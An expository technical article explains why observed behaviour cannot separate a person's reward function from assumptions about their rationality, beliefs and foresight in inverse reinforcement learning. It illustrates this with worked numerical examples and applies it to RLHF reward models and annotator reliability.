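# Why behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from a model of how the person decides in inverse reinforcement learning

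## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and where the human model comes in

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what somebody wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They reported that a large set of reward functions fits the same observed behaviour, which has remained a problem in the field.

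Economists have a parallel tradition called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. In one example, researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips for Google Maps and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. In another, economists studied Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They estimated what car owners want, then calculated how the market would respond to tax rates with no close precedent.

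The Danish case shows why it is useful to infer the reward function. Copying behaviour, known as behavioural cloning, is enough if conditions stay the same, but copied behaviour is a poor guide once prices change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning.

### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states that the world can be in and a set of actions open to the person. Its dynamics give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step away worth γ times the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. Add a reward function R, which attaches the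 number r(s,a) to action a in state s, and the problem is complete. A perfect planner would make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

A person's behaviour is their policy, π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. For example, a person might go to the kitchen every evening and pick a snack 80% of the time and a piece of fruit the other 20%. This example has one state and two actions, so the policy consists of the numbers 0.8 and 0.2.

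An observer can estimate the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an observer can learn the dynamics the same way, because the observed frequencies converge on the true probabilities if every state and action keeps coming up. Theorists therefore usually assume that the observer knows the policy exactly and ask what follows about the reward function, so any ambiguity that remains does not come from a shortage of data.

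### From wants to behaviour and back

To infer what a person wants from a count of evenings, the observer needs a rule that maps each reward function to the policy that a person with that reward function would follow. This rule is the human model, and without it every reward function is as good a guess as any other. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats the model as a function f from reward functions to policies. If the true reward function is R*, the observer sees f(R*), and a reasonable learning method returns some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = f(R*). Inverse reinforcement learning therefore inverts a map, and *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) sets up the problem the same way.

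Two human models dominate the literature. Both need the value of an action, Q(s,a), which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], where V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) available in s.

The optimal model assumes that the person always takes an action with the highest Q:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q(s,a) = V(s).

This fits the kitchen example badly, because an optimal chooser splits evenings between two options only when they are worth exactly the same. The 80% would have to mean that the person values the snack and the fruit equally. Rawat and Rust note more generally that the best policy is almost always a fixed choice in each state, whereas the behaviour in real data looks random.

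The Boltzmann-rational model allows for this. It makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s,b)).

The sum runs over all actions b open in state s, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the model approaches the optimal one. The closely related entropy-regularised model keeps the same formula but changes V, because the person gets a bonus for keeping choices random and takes this bonus into account when valuing the future. Cao and colleagues use this variant, with λ for 1/β. For a single choice with no later consequences, the two models are the same.

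Economists usually explain the formula by supposing that the person takes the best option every evening, given a passing mood that the observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers suppose instead that the person really does randomise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, if the moods are suitably scaled, the two accounts produce identical behaviour from the same reward function, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart. This is harmless for inferring goals, because both accounts map each reward function to the same policy and are therefore the same human model.

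### What stays ambiguous when the human model is right

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Reward functions almost never meet this strict definition, so researchers ask for identifiability "up to" changes they are willing to ignore. Kim and colleagues make this precise by defining which reward functions count as equivalent, then requiring that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they are equivalent.

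The mildest change to a reward is adding a constant. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which may be because it likes B or because it dislikes A. If the reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, the agent seems to like B. Subtracting 1 everywhere makes the reward −1 in A and 0 in B, so the agent seems to dislike A instead, but its choices stay the same.

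A second change is to rescale the rewards, and whether this affects behaviour depends on the human model. Multiplying all rewards by 7 doesn't change what an optimal chooser does, but it makes a Boltzmann-rational chooser favour higher-value actions more strongly, because the differences in value grow. An observer who knows β can therefore recover the scale as well. Under the optimal model, a constant reward function can also explain any behaviour, since every action is then optimal. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, constant rewards imply an even split, which the 80% rules out.

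Potential shaping is the change that does the real damage. Pick any function h of the state, called a potential, and set

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[h(s')] − h(s).

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation and showed that it preserves the optimal policy. The transformation subtracts the reward it added for entering a state when the person leaves that state, so the value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, h(s). The differences in value between actions therefore stay the same, and so do the optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which h is the same in every state.

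An example with a cupboard that is either empty or full of biscuits shows the damage. In the table, γ = 0.9, and h is 2 when the cupboard is full and 0 when it is empty.

| Cupboard now | Action | Cupboard next evening | r | r' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | go shopping | full | −1 | 0.8 |
| empty | stay at home | empty | 0 | 0 |
| full | eat the biscuits | empty | 3 | 1 |
| full | leave them | full | 0 | −0.2 |

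Under r, the person finds shopping a chore but does it to get the biscuits. Under r', the person enjoys shopping and finds a full cupboard slightly annoying. The person behaves the same way every evening in both cases.

Cao and colleagues show how large the set of such alternatives is. For the entropy-regularised model with known β and γ, the reward functions that fit an observed policy are exactly those of the form

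r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')],

where v can be any function of the state and turns out to be the value function of the resulting problem. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. In the kitchen, with a single state, the only freedom left is an added constant.

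The formula works for any policy that gives every action some probability. There is always a reward function that makes this human model fit such a policy, so behaviour in one environment can never refute the model.

Other work covers cases where the model of how the person decides is given. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping. The second, which matters only if rewards also depend on the next state, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same ambiguity for the entropy-regularised model. For the optimal model, the ambiguity covers every change that leaves the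 set of optimal actions the same.

An algorithm that returns a single reward function has therefore picked one from a large set, and Shehab and colleagues observe that researchers have no agreed way of picking. Some ways of picking assume something about the person. Setting v to a constant, for example, makes the reward just the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which amounts to assuming that the person never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods do something equivalent.

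### What a second environment adds

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort these ambiguities by whether an experiment could remove them. They assume an optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the state. No experiment can remove representational ambiguity, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, and a constant reward function can never be ruled out. They regard this kind as mostly a matter of units, like counting in dollars or cents. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions both explain the behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

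In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Watching the agent in the original maze can't show which explanation is right, but watching it after the walls are moved can. In one layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also gives a first idea of how the two rewards compare.

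Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will can recover the reward function to any desired accuracy, up to the choice of units, with a small number of experiments. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between that state and a gamble on the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Estimates from a single environment are much less accurate. In their simulated 10 × 10 mazes, where the best square was worth 10, the best single-maze estimate was off by more than 5 on some square.

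Cao and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for the entropy-regularised model, where two environments are typically enough. Each environment gives a formula for the reward function that contains an unknown value function v. Since the reward function is the same in both environments, the two formulas must agree for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations for the two value functions. If the dynamics or the discount factors differ enough, the solution is unique up to an added constant, and so is the reward function.

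Suppose the shop in the biscuit case starts to deliver, so that an empty cupboard is full the next evening whatever the person does. The choice between shopping and staying at home then depends only on their immediate rewards. The person would mostly stay at home under r but still mostly go out under r', so their behaviour after this one change in the dynamics shows whether shopping was a chore.

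*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two and three environments, and for one environment with two different discount factors. Cao and colleagues warn that being "sufficiently different" may not be enough in practice, because if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward function.

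### The assumption underneath, and the snack

The two-environment result assumes that the human model is known. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows β, γ and the dynamics, and knows that the person follows the entropy-regularised rule. Kim and colleagues likewise treat the reward function as the only unknown, and Amin and Singh assume optimal behaviour. A second environment can partly check these assumptions. If no reward function fits both policies, the observer learns that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

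For the person in the kitchen, the human model is in doubt. The simplest explanation of the 80% is that this person likes the taste of snacks better and prefers fruit only on the odd evening. The person could also be making an error, reaching into the nearer snack drawer out of habit despite preferring the fruit. Or the person could be choosing sensibly given a false belief, such as that the snack is a health bar with less sugar than an apple. Or the person could be short-sighted, caring a good deal about being healthy in ten years but giving those years too little weight at nine in the evening.

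Each explanation pairs a reward function with a human model, and each can produce the same 80%. An unknown human model thus adds an ambiguity beyond the constants and potentials above, and this one affects how someone should act on the person's behalf. Someone stocking the person's kitchen would buy more snacks under the first explanation and move the fruit to the front under the second.

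## Noisy choice against strength of preference

One explanation of the snack was error: the person has a preference and sometimes fails to act on it. This is the simplest case in which a change in the human model makes up for a change in the reward function, and the Boltzmann-rational model shows exactly how much of one makes up for how much of the other. With two options and no later consequences, the model reduces to

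P(snack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β ΔR)),

where ΔR is the reward for the snack minus the reward for the fruit. Solving for the product gives

β ΔR = ln( P(snack) / P(fruit) ).

The person takes the snack on 80% of evenings, so the odds are 4 to 1 and β ΔR = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The formula depends only on this product, so any values of β and ΔR whose product is 1.39 fit equally well.

| β | ΔR | What the pair means |
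|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | strong preference for the snack, frequent slips |
| 1 | 1.39 | moderate preference for the snack, some slips |
| 2 | 0.69 | mild preference for the snack, followed fairly reliably |
| −1 | −1.39 | preference for the fruit, with a tendency to pick the worse option |

The last row sounds perverse, but it fits as well as the others. Only an assumption that β is positive rules it out.

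Watching more evenings doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 1.39 more precise. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a version of this using Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in an unknown quantity changes the probability of the data. When β and ΔR are both unknown, the information matrix has rank one, so more data improve the estimate of their product but don't show which pair of values with that product is the correct one.

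A second environment doesn't help here, though it did settle whether shopping was a chore. If an observer doubles every reward and halves β, every Q doubles and every βQ stays the same, whatever the dynamics. The same problem arises in the economists' model that Rawat and Rust describe. Choices in that model depend on Q/σ, where σ is the size of the passing moods, and σ trades off against the rewards as 1/β does.

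*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people who compare two courses of action, with a temperature that corresponds to 1/β. Doubling the temperature is equivalent to halving every difference in reward. Either change means that a pair people labelled correctly 90% of the time is now labelled correctly 75% of the time. An observer who sees only that drop can't tell whether the people became less careful or the options became closer in reward.

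### When only the unit is missing

For one person with a constant, positive β, not knowing β is mostly harmless. Suppose the person also picks fruit over salad 70% of the time, so that β times the gap between fruit and salad is 0.85. The gap between snack and fruit is then 1.6 times the gap between fruit and salad, whatever β is. The observer knows the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps, which is enough to work out the best plan for this person. The missing scale is a choice of unit, like the choice between dollars and cents in Amin and Singh's example.

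Researchers often set the unit for strength of preference by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models a person's choices with a set of weights on different features and a temperature. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the model requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. With varied enough comparisons, only one combination of weights and temperature then fits the choices. But this convention doesn't measure how much a person cares overall. If two people have the same relative weights and one chooses more decisively, the model counts the whole difference as consistency, even if that person cares more.

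This matters when comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose two housemates, Ana and Ben, have room for only one kind of food. Ana takes the snack 80% of the time and Ben takes the fruit 90% of the time. If β = 1 for both, Ben's preference is stronger, at 2.20 against Ana's 1.39, and the household should buy fruit. If Ana is distracted in the evenings and her β is 0.5, her preference has strength 2.77 and the household should buy snacks.

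The value of β also matters when an inferred reward is weighed against a fixed loss. Suppose keeping snacks in stock requires an extra trip that lowers Ana's reward by 1 in the units of R. Having the snack instead of the fruit is worth the trip if her β is 1, since ΔR is then 1.39, but not if her β is 2, since ΔR is then 0.69.

Language model training contains a trade-off of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of responses, then train the model to earn that reward while paying a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives the policy that best balances the two:

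new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r/τ),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If two responses start out equally likely, τ is 1 and their rewards differ by 1.39, the trained model gives the better one 80% of the time. If the annotators had been twice as consistent, the fitted difference would be 2.77 and the figure would be 94%, although nobody's preferences had changed. Developers can undo a common factor like this by adjusting τ, but a single adjustment can't undo a factor that varies from one kind of prompt to another.

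### When reliability varies between kinds of choice

Suppose the person with the snacks also takes the train to work rather than the bus on 95% of mornings. The odds are 19 to 1, so the product is ln 19 ≈ 2.94. If β is the same in both settings, the preference for the train is 2.1 times as strong as the preference for the snack.

The person may well choose more carefully about the commute, which involves a timetable and a boss, than about food at nine in the evening. If β is three times as high for the commute, then on a scale where the kitchen's β is 1, the preference for the train is 2.94/3 ≈ 0.98, only 0.71 times as strong as the preference for the snack. The snack preference is the stronger of the two whenever the commute's β is more than 2.1 times the kitchen's. A friend helping this person choose between a flat near the station and one near the snack shop would give opposite advice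 depending on whether they assumed a ratio above or below 2.1.

Choosing a unit can't fix this, because it settles one coefficient and there are now two. Asking the person to choose between the flats would show which preference is stronger, but not by how much, and only if β is positive for that choice too. Xing proves more generally that if β can take a different non-negative value for every pair of options, the data fit any reward function that ranks each compared pair the way most choices went. Beyond that ranking, the percentages then give no information about the strength of preference.

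Even the ranking goes if the model includes defaults. Xing defines a default as a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its reward, so that the logarithm of the odds becomes

η + β ΔR,

where η is the default. This covers the person who reaches into the nearer drawer out of habit. Say that this person prefers the fruit by 1, so ΔR = −1, and has β = 1. A pull of 2.39 towards the snack drawer gives 2.39 − 1 = 1.39, and the person takes the snack on 80% of evenings while wanting the fruit. With unrestricted defaults, Xing shows, every reward function fits.

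β varies widely between people where researchers have been able to measure it. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew how much closer one bar was than the other and could estimate each person's β from their choices. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. Choosing correctly 80% of the time would imply that one bar was closer by about 3 steps on the experiment's scale for the least reliable person, but by half a step for the most reliable. The experiment tested eyesight, so β could vary more or less for preferences, but the result gives little support to the habit of assuming one β for everybody.

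### What a wrong coefficient costs

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measures what happens when a robot learns from several types of feedback and assumes the wrong β. A person can demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop the robot partway along one. All three fit the Boltzmann formula, but steering a route by hand is harder than comparing two finished ones, so β should differ between the types of feedback. Earlier work had mostly used a fixed value for every type, often 1.

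Their simulations used 10 × 10 grids with tiles in four colours and a goal in one corner. Each reward function gave every colour a number, and the researchers scaled each set of four numbers to the same length, which fixed the unit. The simulated people first gave feedback five times on each of four reward functions that the robot already knew, so the robot could work out β from the product. They then gave five pieces of feedback about a reward function it did not know.

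Ghosal and colleagues compared this fitted β with a default of β = 1 and with an oracle given the true value. They scored each by normalised regret, where 0 means the robot did as well as it would with the true reward function and 1 means it did no better than acting at random. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the oracle. With the unit fixed, rescaling the rewards can no longer compensate for a wrong β, so the robot gives each piece of feedback too much or too little weight.

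Overestimating β was considerably worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is worse by 1 under their true reward function. Given that reward function, the robot assigns the choice a probability of at most exp(−β). This limit is 0.37 if the robot assumes β = 1 and 0.007 if it assumes β = 5, so a robot that assumes a high β can almost rule out the true reward function after one slip. A robot that assumes a low β stays unsure for longer. If the person never slips, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever finite β the robot assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

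They also simulated people with systematic biases that no value of β reproduces exactly. For people who were both short-sighted and fixated on the most intense moment of a route, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an oracle given the biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference between the last two may be due to chance. For people who were too optimistic about what would happen next, fitting β brought no improvement. A fitted β can therefore compensate for some systematic errors but not others.

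The coefficient β also affects which question the robot should ask. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible routes. Comparisons were better with unreliable people, because a noisy person with many options often picks one that reveals little. A robot that selects its own questions therefore uses β both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. In a simulation with β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, using the correct values was especially important for choosing the question. When the robot assumed β = 10 and every true value was 1 or less, correct values were more important for interpreting the answer.

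Seven people then did the task, with five reward functions each. They gave demonstrations under time pressure, with an agent that kept sliding unless they steered it, and had unlimited time for comparisons. Fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose its own questions (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the simulations.

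The method's bigger limitation is that it needs a known reward function. Ghosal and colleagues could tell participants what each colour was worth, but nobody can assign Ana her taste in food. A β estimated from her choices on an assigned task would help only if it also fit her choices on her own evenings. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention that one could instead fit β by averaging over the possible reward functions. The prior over reward functions then helps to pick the point on the curve.

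### Reward models for language models

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

This is the snack formula with β set to 1, so the reward model learns the product. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Each annotator compares the responses consistently but with personal biases, and these biases have the same spread for everyone, which amounts to everyone having the same β.

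Xing points out that annotators may split evenly over two responses because the responses are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few people notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. The second is more worrying for developers, who particularly want to catch fluent but subtly misleading answers. Votes alone can't separate the two cases, though the time people take to decide may help.

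A varying β can also put responses in the wrong order. In an example of Xing's, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easy to see next to B but hard to see next to A. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, ranks B above A because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

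This case can be detected from the choices, because a single β requires the log-odds around any loop of comparisons to add up to zero, and here they don't. Xing looked for loops that break this rule in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between responses from two language models, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. Such loops made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, where sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average and rarely more than 3.5% (p = 0.008). No set of scores, one per model, fits those votes exactly, though the misfit is small and the evidence for it weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can create loops even if nobody's attention varies. A developer who finds such loops can therefore tell that a common β with one shared reward function is wrong, but not which part to change.

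Several recent papers give each annotator a separate coefficient. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats the coefficient as commitment, with 0 for someone who labels at random and 1 for the ideal annotator. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a mental healthcare dataset, fits a slope and an offset for each expert and bounds them so that extreme values can't explain away contradictory answers. *PEBS* (2026) also calibrates each annotator separately, on the grounds that pooling everyone produces a reward model for an average rater who doesn't exist, but it shrinks the estimates. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes β to give less weight to comparisons where judgement is likely to be biased.

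In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) let β vary by topic as well. They used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating, and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. This gave 308 coefficients, which they estimated together with one reward function for everybody. To get a unique answer, they set β to 1 for every group on the first topic.

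That constraint fixes 14 coefficients, which sets the scale but also assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on the first topic. Any error in that assumption affects the other estimates. Fixing one coefficient would be enough to set the scale, given enough comparisons in each group and topic, because all the groups share one reward function.

The evaluation by Liu and colleagues would mostly miss such an error. They checked whether the learned reward function picks the better response, and doubling every reward would not change which response it picks. It picked the better response more often when their method chose the training questions and annotators. In one test, the responses it picked had an average human rating of 69.7, against 68.7 with random choices. They also found that the method tolerated sizeable errors in β, but they put those errors only into the step that chooses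 the questions and annotators.

That study's estimates of who is reliable all depend on the shared reward function. If one annotator's log-odds are half the size of everyone else's, a model with one reward function and separate coefficients estimates that this annotator is half as reliable. The survey of RLHF also describes personalised reward models, which give each annotator separate rewards and can instead attribute the difference to the annotator caring half as much. Both models fit the same labels, so an annotator who doesn't much mind whether a response is blunt or polite can look exactly like one who isn't paying attention. According to the survey, it is still an open question when sparse and conflicting comparisons identify such quantities.

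## False beliefs and short-sightedness against unusual goals

Two explanations of the snack remain. The person may think it is a health bar, or may give little weight at nine in the evening to being healthy in ten years. Even an observer who knows exactly how noisy the person's choices are may be unable to tell either explanation from a different reward function, so the examples below set β to 1.

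### Probability times utility

Suppose somebody walks home the long way every evening to avoid a street with a loose dog, and counts the extra time and effort as a loss of 5. The person may think the dog bites one evening in ten and count a bite as a loss of 100, or may think it bites every other evening and count a bite as a loss of 20. The expected loss from taking the street is 10 in both cases, so the detour is worth taking.

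If the dog really bites one evening in ten, these two people need opposite advice. The person who would lose 100 from a bite has judged the risk correctly and should keep taking the detour. The person who would lose 20 gives up 3 every evening to avoid an expected loss of only 2 on the street, and would gain from learning the true risk.

The same thing happens with any choice under uncertainty. Let p(s) be the believed probability of state s and u(s,x) the value of option x in that state. Behaviour depends on the expected value Σ p(s) u(s,x), so an observer can pick any positive function f(s) and replace the pair with

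p'(s) = p(s) f(s) / Z and u'(s,x) = u(s,x) / f(s), where Z = Σ p(s) f(s).

The f(s) cancels in every term, so each option's expected value is divided by Z and the ranking stays the same. If f is chosen so that Z = 1, the expected values and the Boltzmann choice probabilities also stay the same.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because u' can give the same thing a different value in different states. Jacques Drèze, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind worked on it. If the value of money doesn't depend on the state, bets can reveal the belief. For example, a ticket might cost 1 and pay 5 if the dog is in a biting mood that evening. A walker who believes the chance of this is 10% values the ticket at 0.5 and refuses it, while one who believes it is 50% values the ticket at 2.5 and buys it.

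The bet fails to tell the two walkers apart if money can be worth more on some evenings than on others. In the dog example, f is 5 for biting evenings and 5/9 for the rest. Dividing the value of money by f makes it a fifth as large on biting evenings and 1.8 times as large on the others. A walker who believes the chance of a bite is 50% then values the payout at 0.5 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and the price at 1, and so refuses the ticket, as the other walker does.

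Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that if value is assumed to be state-independent, an analyst who observes choices from a rich enough variety of menus can recover both beliefs and tastes, even if both fluctuate at random. An analyst who also sees which state occurred can check whether the beliefs were correct.

Duraj's example is an employer who hires applicants from one group more often than from another, although both groups succeed at the job half the time. Suppose a success is worth 4 to the employer and a failure is worth −4, so an applicant with an even chance of success is worth 0. The employer may wrongly believe that the favoured group succeeds 75% of the time, so each of its members seems worth 2. Or the employer may have correct beliefs but like the group, so that a success by one of its members is worth 7 and a failure −3, which also averages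 2. The hiring rates are the same in both cases, but publishing the success rates would close the gap in hiring if it came from a false belief and leave it unchanged if it came from a preference.

### The general formula for sequential choices

When choices have later consequences, the relevant beliefs are about the dynamics, meaning where each action leads. Let π be any policy that gives every action some probability. Now choose any believed dynamics p', any discount factor γ' below 1, any positive noise scale σ' (which is 1/β) and any function V of the state. The reward function

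r'(s,a) = σ' log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ' Σ p'(s'|s,a) V(s')

makes an entropy-regularised person with those beliefs, that patience and that noise follow π exactly. The sum runs over the possible next states s'. Cao and colleagues' formula, which described what stays ambiguous when the human model is right, has the same shape. But nothing in the proof requires p', γ' or σ' to be the true ones.

The proof uses the soft Bellman equation, which defines the value function of an entropy-regularised person:

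V(s) = σ' log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ'), where Q(s,a) = r'(s,a) + γ' Σ p'(s'|s,a) V(s').

Substituting r' into Q cancels the terms for the future and leaves Q(s,a) = σ' log π(a|s) + V(s). Therefore

exp(Q(s,a)/σ') = π(a|s) exp(V(s)/σ').

The probabilities in each state add up to one, so summing exp(Q(s,a)/σ') over actions gives exp(V(s)/σ'). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by σ' gives back V(s), so the chosen V solves the equation. Kang proves for σ' = 1 that applying the right-hand side to two candidate solutions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ' times its previous value, so there can be only one solution. Dividing all rewards by σ' extends this result to other noise scales. V is therefore this person's value function. Under the model, the probability of action a is exp(Q(s,a)/σ') divided by its sum over actions. The factor exp(V(s)/σ') cancels, which leaves π(a|s).

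In the biscuit cupboard example, suppose the person goes shopping on 70% of the evenings when the cupboard is empty and eats the biscuits on 75% of the evenings when it is full. To rule out potential shaping, assume that doing nothing (staying at home or leaving the biscuits alone) has a reward of 0. For each combination of belief and discount factor, exactly one reward function then fits this behaviour.

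| Believed chance that the shop has biscuits | γ' | Reward for shopping | Reward for eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | −0.79 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.52 | 2.74 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.28 |

Suppose the shop really has biscuits one time in five. If the person knows this, they must enjoy the trip, since the biscuits alone wouldn't justify it, and they should keep going. If they believe the shop always has biscuits and γ' is 0.9, shopping is a chore worth −0.79. The expected value of the biscuits from a trip is only 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.74 = 0.49, which is less than 0.79, so the person would do better to stay at home. An impatient person with γ' = 0.5 values tomorrow's biscuits less, so the 70% again implies that they like shopping.

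False beliefs also make potential shaping more harmful. Rawat and Rust note that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only under the dynamics used to define it. A person with false beliefs acts on the dynamics they believe in, but their best plan depends on the real ones. Suppose the observer knows that the person wrongly thinks the shop always has biscuits, but no longer knows that doing nothing is worth 0. Setting V to zero in the formula gives a second reward function for this person, under which shopping beats staying at home by 0.85. It fits the person's behaviour as well as the one that makes shopping a chore. In the real shop, the best plan is to keep going under one reward function and to stop under the other, so knowing the false belief exactly isn't enough to give good advice.

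### Counting the unknowns

A count of the unknowns shows how far behaviour falls short. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| rewards. For each state and action there are |S| believed probabilities, which add up to one, so |S||A|(|S|−1) of them are free. With the discount factor, the total is

1 + |S||A| + |S||A|(|S|−1) = 1 + |S|²|A|.

The policy supplies |S|(|A|−1) numbers, which is 3 for three states and two actions. There are 19 unknowns in that case, or 20 if the noise scale is also unknown. Rawat and Rust give a different total, 1 + |S|(|A|−1) + |S|²|A|, which would be 22. Their formula seems to leave out one reward per state and to count every transition probability as free. With either total, there are more unknowns than the policy supplies numbers. Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the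 true probabilities.

Another common restriction, which Amin and Singh also use, is that rewards depend only on the state. The formula must then give the same r' for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b

σ' log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ' Σ [p'(s'|s,a) − p'(s'|s,b)] V(s').

If reward depends only on the state, the person can prefer one action to another only because of where they think it leads. For fixed beliefs, discount factor and noise scale, this gives |S|(|A|−1) equations. Adding a constant to the value function V changes nothing, so V has only |S| − 1 free values, and most policies can't satisfy all the equations. The policy in the cupboard example can't, because going shopping implies that a full cupboard is better than an empty one, and eating the biscuits implies the reverse. An observer who is sure the person knows that shopping fills the cupboard and eating empties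 it can therefore reject the idea that reward depends only on the state.

An observer who isn't sure about the person's beliefs can't reject this explanation. For three states and two actions, making rewards depend only on the state reduces the unknowns from 19 to 16, which is still far more than 3. If the values in V are spread widely enough, some beliefs always satisfy the equation. In the cupboard example, suppose V is 2 higher for a full cupboard than for an empty one, with γ' = 0.9 and σ' = 1. The behaviour then fits someone who thinks that eating the biscuits makes a full cupboard tomorrow 61 percentage points more likely than leaving them there. The record of evenings doesn't rule out this absurd belief, so the observer needs to know something about people to reject it.

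### How much the future counts

Foresight works the same way. Suppose the snack is worth 2 more than the fruit this evening, but the fruit brings a health benefit h later. If the person weights that benefit by w, the difference in value is 2 − wh. The 80% fixes this difference at 1.39, so wh must be 0.61.

If the person weighs the future in full, the health benefit h is worth 0.61 and the snack, worth 2, is the better choice. If they give the future a weight of 0.25, h is 2.45 and the fruit is better, although they choose it only one evening in five. The fruit becomes the better choice when the weight falls below about 0.31. If they don't look past tonight at all, the weight is zero. The snack would then have to be worth 1.39 to explain the same choices, and h could have any value.

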